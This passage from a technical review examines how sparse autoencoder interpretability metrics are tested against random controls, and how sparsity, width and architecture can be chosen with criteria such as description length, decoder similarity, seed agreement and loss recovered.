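$$H = -\sum_t p_t \log p_t$$

where p_t is the share of the latent's total strength that falls on token t. The entropy is zero if the latent is active on only one token, and it rises as the activity spreads over more tokens. In trained models, entropy increased in later layers. In the random-weight models, it tended to stay low. One latent from a random-weight model was active on the token "lat" in "latimes", "superlativeness" and the surname "Dovlatov", which have nothing in common except those letters.

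Computing this entropy requires no concept labels or judge, but a builder cannot simply choose the SAE with the highest value. The noise variant also had high entropy, because its latents were active on unrelated tokens. The trained model stood out because some of its latents had both high entropy and a good description, meaning that they were active on many different tokens with something recognisable in common, which still took a judge to establish.

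Karvonen and colleagues ran several SAEBench metrics on trained and random versions of Pythia-1B. SAEs from the trained model did much better on sparse probing and SCR, but only slightly better on automated interpretability. On TPP, SAEs from the random model did better, which adds to the evidence against that metric. Classifiers that used the whole activation were 94% accurate on the trained model and 84% on the random one. The words themselves therefore provide much of the information needed for the probing tasks, even when the language model has learned nothing.

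Earlier results were more favourable to existing metrics. Bricken and colleagues found that interpretability ratings separated trained one-layer models from random ones. Karvonen, Wright and colleagues found that their SAEs captured considerably more board structure in a trained chess model than in a random one. Heap and colleagues suggest that language is different from chess because rare words often have rare meanings, so sparse structure in text already corresponds to concepts. A useful chess concept such as a knight fork need not be rare or visible in any single token.

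### Image models and human annotations

In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, Klotz, Dantas and colleagues report a set of metrics that did pass a random control. They trained SAEs on two image encoders, CLIP and DINOv2, and used two collections of labelled pictures. CUB has 312 annotated bird attributes, such as bill shape, and COCO has labels for 80 kinds of object.

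Their method has three steps:

1. For each attribute, find the latent that is active on the same pictures, as measured by the F1 score. A second version combines up to three latents and counts the attribute as detected if any of them is active.
2. Use an image editor to make pairs of pictures that differ in one respect, for example by changing a bird's breast from plain to spotted or removing an umbrella from a scene.
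3. Check whether the matched latents for the added attribute switch on and those for the removed attribute switch off.

For the bird pictures, the score in the last step is the average change in the latents for added attributes minus the average change in the latents for removed ones. For the scenes, where the edits only remove things, the score is the drop in activity. The score is zero if the edits don't change the latents' activity.

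Klotz and colleagues compared trained SAEs with an untrained SAE and with random activations. The matching score fell clearly for both controls, and the editing score fell almost to zero. Three existing metrics separated the conditions less well. One, which measures whether the pictures that activate a latent resemble each other, hardly changed. Another, which trains a predictor to link latents to attributes, separated the conditions on COCO but not on the bird pictures. The third, which measures whether pictures close together in the encoder's representation stay close in the SAE's latents, was higher for the untrained SAE than for the trained ones. This may be because random projections often preserve distances well.

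Klotz and colleagues used human annotations as a fixed target for each attribute, and their image edits ruled out many accidental matches. A latent that responds to tennis courts may match the label "sports ball" because courts and balls occur together, but it should stay active when only the ball is removed. Pictures are sometimes hard to judge without such targets. When Korznikov and colleagues inspected pictures that activated trained and random SAEs for CLIP, the difference between the two was not always clear.

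Labels alone cannot explain the success, however, because the predictor that failed on the bird pictures also used them, as did the probing tests in which Korznikov and colleagues found only small gaps. The matching score uses each latent's own on or off state, whereas sparse probing is less affected by weak activity in the wrong places. Klotz and colleagues also had an easier task. Their SAEs had at most 4,096 latents, which leaves less room for chance matches than 73,728, and they compared them with an untrained control that had learned nothing, rather than with a soft-frozen decoder, which has learned a lot.

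### Moderate widths

Klotz and colleagues recommend moderate widths. They found that an untrained SAE's matching score rose steadily between 128 and 4,096 latents, so they subtracted it from the trained SAE's score at each width. On CLIP's representations of the bird pictures, the corrected score was highest at 512 latents for BatchTopK, 256 for Matryoshka and 2,048 for TopK, while JumpReLU's kept rising up to 4,096. TopK's editing score peaked at a much smaller width than its matching score and then fell sharply. On COCO, the editing scores of BatchTopK and TopK declined beyond about 1,000 latents, but Matryoshka's rose until 2,048. The declines were mostly milder on DINOv2.

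The best width thus depended on the pictures, the encoder, the design and the score. On the bird pictures, though, reconstruction of new pictures, which can be measured without labels, supported a similar choice of width for BatchTopK and Matryoshka. It got worse as width increased, which suggests that these SAEs had overfitted a small dataset. On COCO, reconstruction kept improving with width, so it gave no reason to stop at a moderate size.

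Human annotations also influenced the choice of sparsity. Klotz and colleagues set k to 32 for three of their four designs because that is the average number of attributes per picture in CUB. They later tried five values of k from 8 to 128 with TopK and concluded that 16 and 32 gave the best compromise, but they judged this by agreement with the same annotations. The number of features an image encoder uses per picture may differ from the number of attributes the annotators marked.

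### What controls cannot show

Failing to detect learning and favouring human concepts are different faults in a metric. The score for preserving neighbours uses no human labels, yet it was higher for an untrained SAE than for a trained one. The matching score depends entirely on human labels and passed the same control, so a metric that passes a random control can still depend on human concepts.

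An SAE that had learned real but unnamed features of the encoder would still get a matching score close to a random control's. Subtracting the random score corrects for chance matches, but the result still depends on which attributes were chosen.

The bird pictures contain a mild case of this. Klotz and colleagues looked at the pictures that most strongly activated the latents matched to "orange upperparts". All showed orange birds, but in three of the four the orange was on the underparts, so they counted as errors under the labels. The SAE may have found a feature for orange plumage in general, whereas the annotators labelled the parts of the bird separately. Klotz and colleagues also suggest that some latents without a match may capture low-level or background properties that are important for the encoder.

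Controls also cannot show that trained SAEs have learned nothing. Korznikov and colleagues describe their work as a criticism of evaluation methods, not a judgment of SAEs, and Heap and colleagues likewise do not claim that SAEs miss what trained models have learned. Controls cannot show which of two trained SAEs is better either, because a metric could easily separate trained SAEs from random ones and still be too noisy to show whether BatchTopK or Matryoshka is better.

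### A minimum set of controls

Korznikov and colleagues propose a short protocol for anyone who introduces a new SAE architecture and wants to use standard metrics as evidence that it has learned meaningful features:

1. Train the three restricted versions alongside the new SAE, with the same data and settings. Draw the frozen decoder's directions from a distribution with the same covariance as real activations, and draw the starting directions for the other two evenly from all directions.
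2. Score all four SAEs on every metric used to support the claim.
3. Repeat with several random seeds where possible, to see whether the gaps are stable.
4. Report the gap for each metric separately, without combining them into a single pass or fail.

Each of their SAEs took about 12 hours to train on one A100 GPU, so the three controls add about 36 hours per setting, or about 108 hours with three seeds. Anyone using the protocol to choose a width should repeat the controls at every width, since wider random SAEs have more chance matches.

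The protocol does not include a random language model, although Heap and colleagues recommend one as a routine baseline. Restricted SAEs cannot replace it, because they still take the activations of a trained model as input. An SAE could beat all three restricted versions by learning a clean latent for every token in the vocabulary. Only a comparison with the random language model would show that much of its score did not depend on what the language model had learned.

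## Attempts to choose sparsity, width and architecture without human concepts

Random controls can show that a metric fails to detect learning, but a builder still has to choose among SAEs that have learned something. Several researchers have looked for criteria that use only the activations, the SAE's weights or the language model's predictions. Most address only one or two of sparsity, width and architecture, and some lead to opposite settings.

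### The shortest description of the activations

The minimum description length (MDL) principle, a general method in statistics, is to choose the model that allows data to be sent in the shortest message. To send a large collection of activations using an SAE, someone can send the decoder once and then, for each activation, state which latents are active and how strongly. If the SAE has captured real regularities in the activations, the message should be short.

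The idea reached sparse dictionaries through image processing. *Sparse coding and dictionary learning based on the MDL principle* (2010) notes that researchers mostly set the parameters of such dictionaries by cross-validation or ad hoc methods, and proposes MDL as an objective alternative. Its message includes the strengths, the effects of rounding them, and the errors the dictionary leaves. In *An MDL framework for sparse coding and dictionary learning*, Ramírez and Sapiro (2011) called the resulting algorithms "completely parameter free" and applied them to image denoising, image classification and video. Researchers can check denoising without human concepts by adding noise to a clean picture and comparing the denoised version with the original, but a language model's activations have no clean original to compare against.

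Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, applied MDL to SAEs. Their simplest estimate of the number of bits per activation is an upper bound:

$$\text{bits} \lesssim L_0\,(B + \log_2 m)$$

Encoding each active latent takes B bits for its strength and log₂ m bits to identify it among the m latents. For a GPT-2 SAE with 25,000 latents, an L0 of 65 and 7 bits per strength, this gives 65 × (7 + 14.6), or about 1,405 bits. Sending the 768 numbers of the raw activation at 7 bits each would take 5,376 bits.

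Ayonrinde and colleagues also consider an SAE with one latent for every possible activation. GPT-2's vocabulary has 50,257 tokens, so there are 50,257¹²⁸ possible texts of 128 tokens, and identifying one takes about 1,999 bits. They give the total as 13,993 bits, which is 7 times 1,999. But their formula adds 7 bits rather than multiplying by 7, so the total should be about 2,006. This SAE still needs more bits than the ordinary one, but by a much smaller margin.

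A builder could shorten that message by giving latents only to activations that occur in the data. Identifying one of 8 billion activations takes only 33 bits. The decoder would then have to contain every activation, at 5,376 bits each, so MDL would still rule out this SAE if the description length included the decoder. Ayonrinde and colleagues leave the decoder out because the sender transmits it only once, so its length per activation becomes negligible in a large dataset. This is reasonable for SAEs of ordinary width, but it removes the penalty that rules out memorising the data.

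They handle errors by setting a limit in advance. Their procedure has five steps:

1. Set the largest acceptable error, measured either by reconstruction or by the model's predictions.
2. Train SAEs with different widths and sparsities that all meet this limit.
3. Round the latents' strengths as coarsely as the limit allows.
4. Compute the number of bits from how often each latent takes each value.
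5. Choose the SAE that needs the fewest bits.

### A worked example with GPT-2

The limit on error can determine the result. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, give the L0 and squared error of eight GPT-2 SAEs that they trained on 300 million tokens. We can use these numbers to compare widths with a message that includes the latents, the error and the dictionary:

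$$\text{bits} \approx L_0\,(B + \log_2 m) + \frac{n}{2}\log_2\frac{E}{E_{\min}} + \frac{m\,n\,B}{N}$$

Here n is 768, N is 300 million, B is again 7, E is the squared error, and E_min is the lowest of the eight squared errors. The middle term gives the extra bits needed to correct a larger error, assuming the errors are random noise spread evenly over all 768 dimensions.

| Width | L0 | Squared error | Bits for latents | Extra bits for error | Bits for dictionary | Total |
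|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 768 | 35.2 | 2.72 | 584 | 482 | 0 | 1,066 |
| 12,288 | 43.9 | 1.46 | 904 | 137 | 0 | 1,041 |
| 49,152 | 42.4 | 1.21 | 958 | 33 | 1 | 992 |
| 98,304 | 43.9 | 1.14 | 1,035 | 0 | 2 | 1,037 |

By this calculation, the SAE with 49,152 latents gives the shortest message of the eight. If the builder instead sets a limit on the error and counts only the bits for latents, a limit of 1.5 selects 12,288 latents and a limit of 1.2 selects 98,304. If the errors were confined to half as many dimensions, the middle column of extra bits would halve and the SAE with 768 latents would give the shortest message. None of these calculations uses a human concept, but the preferred width varies by a factor of 128 depending on what the builder assumes about error.

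### What description length selected, and what it would select

Ayonrinde and colleagues ran their procedure on MNIST, a set of images of handwritten digits, with a squared-error limit of 0.015. The shortest message came from an SAE of intermediate sparsity and width, whose latents looked like pen strokes that several digits could share. Denser, narrower SAEs had latents that looked like small fragments of digits, and sparser, wider ones had latents that looked almost like whole digits.

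The evidence that MDL led to a good choice is therefore that people find strokes a sensible way to divide up a digit. *Interpretability as Compression*, a forum version of the paper, presents description length as a "more principled proxy for human interpretability". It also considers only SAEs in which each latent makes sense separately from the others, because people can hold only a few concepts in working memory. A nonlinear decoder might give a shorter message, but it could violate this requirement.

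MDL does correct one fault of sparsity. Suppose two independent features are each active on 10% of tokens. An SAE can lower its L0 from 0.20 to 0.19 by adding a third latent for the cases in which both are active. If we count the bits needed to state whether each latent is on, using the entropy

$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

the two original latents cost 2H(0.10), or 0.938 bits per token, and the three latents cost 2H(0.09) + H(0.01), or 0.954. MDL therefore keeps the two features, where sparsity would replace them. Ayonrinde and colleagues show that the result reverses if the two features occur together often enough.

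In the earlier example of mammals (10% of tokens) and pigs (2%), the same calculation favours absorption. Separate latents take H(0.10) + H(0.02) = 0.610 bits, and the absorbed pair takes H(0.08) + H(0.02) = 0.544 bits. Ayonrinde and colleagues suggest a different code for hierarchies, in which the sender sends the state of "pig" only when "mammal" is active. This takes H(0.10) + 0.10 × H(0.20) = 0.541 bits, slightly less than with absorption. So whether MDL selects the absorbed SAE depends on whether the builder's code allows for hierarchies.

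### Setting L0 from the latents' directions

A builder who has already fixed the width cannot use MDL to choose L0. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) point out in *Sparse but Wrong* that MDL compares SAEs with nearly equal errors, but changing L0 at a fixed width changes the error. They propose a different signal, based on what goes wrong when L0 is too low.

Suppose an SAE may use only one latent per token. Feature A occurs alone on 40% of tokens and together with feature B on another 40%, and each feature has a strength of 1 when it occurs. A latent that points along A misses B whenever both occur, so the average squared error is 0.4. A latent that points halfway between A and B reconstructs the pair perfectly and has an error of 0.5 when A occurs alone, so the average is 0.2. Training therefore favors the mixed latent. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso prove that when L0 is below the true value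 in such a model, the correct dictionary is not even a local minimum of the error.

One experiment used five perpendicular features, each active 40% of the time, with the fifth positively correlated with the other four. An SAE with the true L0 of 2 learned all five exactly. When an SAE started at this correct solution but had its L0 set to 1.8, training moved the latents for the other four features towards the fifth feature. When the correlation was negative, these latents moved away from it. In a larger model with 50 features and a true L0 of 11, an SAE with an L0 of 5 had a squared error of 2.73, compared with 4.88 for the true features under the same limit, so choosing by reconstruction would favour the SAE over the correct dictionary.

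If latents mix the same features, their directions become more similar to each other. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso measure this by the average absolute cosine similarity over all pairs of latents:

$$c_{\text{dec}} = \frac{2}{m(m-1)} \sum_{i<j} |\cos(d_i, d_j)|$$

The builder trains SAEs with different values of L0 and looks for the lowest c_dec. With the 50 features, c_dec was lowest at the true L0 of 11. The minimum stayed close to 11 when Chanin and Garriga-Alonso packed the features into 40 dimensions. When they trained SAEs with only 25 latents, it was at about 7.6, the average number of the 25 most common features that are active at once. The right L0 depends on the width, so a builder who has chosen a poor width can at best find the right L0 for that width.

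The signal was less clear on language models. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained BatchTopK SAEs with 32,768 latents on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B. On Llama, c_dec had a clear minimum. On layer 5 of Gemma, it fell steeply from a high value at low L0, then stayed almost flat over a long range that included its minimum. For both models, the steep drop ended at an L0 of about 200, which was also where the SAEs did best on more than 100 sparse probing tasks from Kantamneni and colleagues.

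Probing for human concepts confirmed the result on language models, and it may also have influenced the rule for choosing L0. In the artificial data, the rule was to take the L0 with the lowest c_dec. On language models, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso point to the bend in the c_dec curve, because it matches the best probing scores even where the minimum is elsewhere. On layer 12 of Gemma, for example, c_dec for JumpReLU SAEs was lowest at an L0 of 250 to 300, but the bend matched the probing peak better.

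The similarity between latents involves no concepts, so if it independently gives the same L0 as probing, the probing result is less likely to be an accident of the concept list. This argument would be stronger if someone fixed the rule for finding the bend in advance and then tested it on new models. Chanin later found this family of probing tasks to be the most reliable of the SAEBench metrics he audited. An L0 of 200 is above SAEBench's recommended range.

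Chanin and Garriga-Alonso advise using c_dec mainly to rule out an L0 that is clearly too low, and combining it with probing where possible. They think it is most useful for SAEs for biology or chemistry models, which have no labelled probing tasks. Without such tasks, nobody could repeat the probing check on those models.

The measure can compare SAEs of the same design and width but is a poor general measure of quality. Random directions in a space as large as Gemma's are almost perpendicular, so a decoder that has learned nothing can look nearly ideal. The measure also relies on the model's features being almost perpendicular. If some features lie close together, such as those for neighbouring days of the week arranged in a circle, an SAE that recovered them correctly would get a worse score.

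Chanin and Garriga-Alonso mention another method, by Lee and colleagues (2025), which adds latents for each activation until their combined length is close to the activation's length. This method needs no preset L0, but it has another setting that may affect how many latents become active. It also seems to give a much higher L0 than most researchers consider practical.

### Agreement between training runs

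If SAEs recover a model's own features, two SAEs that start from different random weights should find the same ones. Paulo and Belrose (2025) tested this in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* by training SAEs on the same data in the same order with different random seeds. They paired the latents of two SAEs by cosine similarity, as SynthSAEBench pairs latents with true features, once using the encoder weights and once using the decoder weights. They counted a latent as shared if it had the same partner both times, with a similarity of at least 0.7.

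Two SAEs trained on Pythia-160M, with 32,768 latents each, shared 42% of their latents. Two trained on Llama 3 8B, with 131,072 latents each, shared 30%. Comparing more SAEs only slowly reduced the share of latents without a counterpart. With nine SAEs for Pythia, about 35% of the latents in each still had no counterpart in any of the other eight.

Calculating this agreement requires no human concepts, so a builder could choose the settings that maximise it. On Pythia, agreement was higher with narrower SAEs, a lower k and longer training. On GPT-2, ReLU and Gated SAEs agreed more than TopK SAEs, and earlier studies found that more than 90% of latents in narrower ReLU SAEs were shared. A builder who maximised agreement would therefore tend to choose a small ReLU SAE with few active latents, although ReLU came last on most SAEBench metrics, including reconstruction.

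SAEs trained from different seeds can agree closely even when their features are wrong. If an absorbed latent or a mixture of correlated features gives a lower loss, every SAE can learn it. Shared starting weights can also produce agreement. Paulo and Belrose learned from Google DeepMind that every SAE in the original Gemma Scope collection started from the same seed, and they warn that this probably affected another study that found similar latents in neighbouring layers.

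Agreement can also be low when the features are right. Suppose a model has four times as many features as an SAE has latents, the features are all equally useful for reconstruction, and each SAE perfectly recovers a random quarter of them. Two SAEs would then share only 25% of their latents. Paulo and Belrose found some support for this kind of explanation, since the latents that were active least often tended to appear in only one SAE. But many unshared latents were active more often than the average shared one, so rarity cannot fully explain the low agreement.

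Paulo and Belrose used a language model to judge whether unshared latents meant anything. Shared latents had better descriptions on average, but some unshared ones also scored well. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases and had a detection score of 0.865, although its similarity to its partner was only 0.10. This suggests that a single SAE misses features that people would recognise. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE gives one useful way to divide up activation space, not a complete list of the features the model uses.

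Using artificial data with known features, researchers could test without a judge whether the latents that several seeds share are also the ones that match true features. They would pair latents both across seeds and with the true features, using SynthSAEBench's pairing method, which Chanin and Garriga-Alonso took from Song and colleagues (2025).

### Whether any width is the right one

Someone building a sparse autoencoder might hope that one width gives a complete list of the model's basic features. Leask and colleagues call such a list canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic. A list is atomic if no feature on it is a combination of others. They tested completeness and atomicity separately.

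Stitching tests whether an SAE is complete by adding latents to it from a wider SAE. If adding a latent lowers the reconstruction error, the latent supplies information that the narrower SAE lacks. If the error rises, the narrower SAE already represents that information, and the added latent duplicates it. Testing every combination would take too long, so each latent's similarity to those in the narrower SAE is used to predict its effect. In the GPT-2 SAEs, latents whose similarity to every latent in the narrower SAE was below 0.7 mostly lowered the error.

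By this threshold, 657 (43%) of the 1,536 latents in the second-narrowest SAE had no close counterpart in the 768-latent SAE. One of these latents responded to the phrase "make sure". On texts that activated it, the narrower SAE's error rose by 0.589, compared with 0.293 for the wider one. Establishing that the narrower SAE was incomplete therefore did not require naming any latents.

One test of whether the latents of wide SAEs are atomic used a second SAE, a meta-SAE, trained on the 49,152 decoder directions of a GPT-2 SAE. The meta-SAE had 2,304 latents and used about four of them to rebuild each direction. A latent for Albert Einstein, for example, split into parts for scientists, famous people, Germany and a few other things. The meta-SAE explained 55% of the variance in the directions. Four latents chosen from 2,304 random directions would explain only about 5% of a random direction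 in 768 dimensions, so the wide SAE's latents do share parts. The other 45% of the variance could be specific to each latent, so the result does not show that the latents are only combinations of shared parts.

GPT-4o-mini read descriptions of a latent's parts and chose the right latent out of five 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. The parts' directions were also similar to those of latents in an ordinary SAE with 3,072 latents, and this comparison did not need a judge.

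Leask and colleagues blame the sparsity penalty. Suppose a model represents three colours and three shapes. An SAE with six latents needs two to represent a blue square. One with nine latents can give each combination its own latent and use only one, so sparsity favours the combinations. A simple form of MDL that counts bits favours them too. If all nine combinations are equally common, the nine latents take 9H(1/9), or 4.5 bits, while the six take 6H(1/3), or 5.5.

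They conclude that no single width gives a complete and atomic list, and that builders should try several widths and choose the one that suits their task. Their methods do not determine which width that is. If the task is to detect gender or remove knowledge of biology, the choice of width again depends on human concepts.

### Effects on the model's output

Another approach is to measure how latents affect the language model's predictions. The simplest such measure is loss recovered, which kept rising as Leask and colleagues widened their GPT-2 SAEs. It went from 0.915 with 768 latents to 0.980 with 98,304, against a baseline that sets the activation to zero. The gain shrank from 0.027 for the first doubling of width to 0.002 for the last, so a builder could stop when another doubling no longer seemed worthwhile, but the score doesn't determine how small a gain is too small.

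Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, proposed measuring how sparse the effects of individual latents are on later computation. The assumption is that removing a good latent should change a few things and leave most others alone. They report that this measure generally improved with SAE size, as did their scores for recovering features they had expected and for explaining latents' activity. The measure therefore also favours wider SAEs over the range they tested.

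Sparse effects are a reasonable sign that a latent has a single function, but some real features may have broad effects. A feature for French text should change the probability of thousands of words, while a latent for one French phrase might affect only a few. Splitting a general feature into specific ones could therefore improve the score. A builder who relied on this score might choose an SAE that Leask and colleagues would consider too finely divided.

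### Checking a criterion without human concepts

The criteria do not agree on which SAE is best. In the table, a dash means that the results give no clear preference.

| Criterion | Sparsity | Width | Architecture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Description length | Depends on the accepted error | Depends on the accepted error | – |
| Similarity between latents | L0 of about 200 | – | – |
| Agreement between seeds | Low L0 | Narrow | ReLU or Gated over TopK |
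| Loss recovered | High L0 | Wide | BatchTopK at low L0 |
| Sparse effects on the model | – | Wide | – |

A builder who wants to avoid human concepts therefore has to decide which criterion to trust, and most of the evidence for that decision involves human concepts. Ayonrinde and colleagues looked at pen strokes, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso used probes, and Paulo and Belrose used a judge. The clearest case is Bricken and colleagues, who, according to Ayonrinde and colleagues, had found that an information measure could identify the correct number of features in synthetic data. They dropped a similar criterion on a language model, partly because it disagreed with their own judgement of the latents. The criterion may have been a bad one for real activations, but the same reason would also have counted against a good criterion that found features people don't recognise.

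Checking a criterion against human concepts relies on them less than using them to choose each SAE. A builder could test c_dec on language models that have labelled concepts and then use it on a chemistry model that has none. This works only if c_dec relates to good features in the same way in both kinds of model. That may not hold, since Locatello and colleagues found that settings chosen with labels on one image dataset transferred poorly to others.

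Synthetic data avoids the problem, and c_dec is the selection rule with the best support from such data. However, researchers must build assumptions about the features into the data. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso describe SynthSAEBench as a lower-bound test, since its features are linear directions by construction, as SAEs require. An SAE design that fails this test is unlikely to work on a language model, but one that passes may still fail there. The same applies to selection rules, so synthetic data can give strong evidence against a rule but only limited evidence for it.

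Causal tests use the real language model, and some of them need no human concepts. Stitching shows directly that a narrow SAE lacks information. But tests that replace the whole activation cannot show whether an SAE has divided information correctly among its latents. They would give the same score to the absorbed SAE for mammals and pigs as to the one with separate latents. To distinguish the two, researchers have to change individual latents and know what effect to expect. Makelov and colleagues knew this for sentences with two names because people had already worked out how GPT-2 small completes them.

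Their control test nearly removes the human part, since a program chooses which latents to change. A builder could go further by picking random pairs of activations and counting how many latents the program must change to turn one into the other. However, an SAE with one latent per activation would always need only two changes, switching one latent off and another on. So the builder would have to add a penalty for width, such as the decoder's share of the description length, and decide how much weight to give it.
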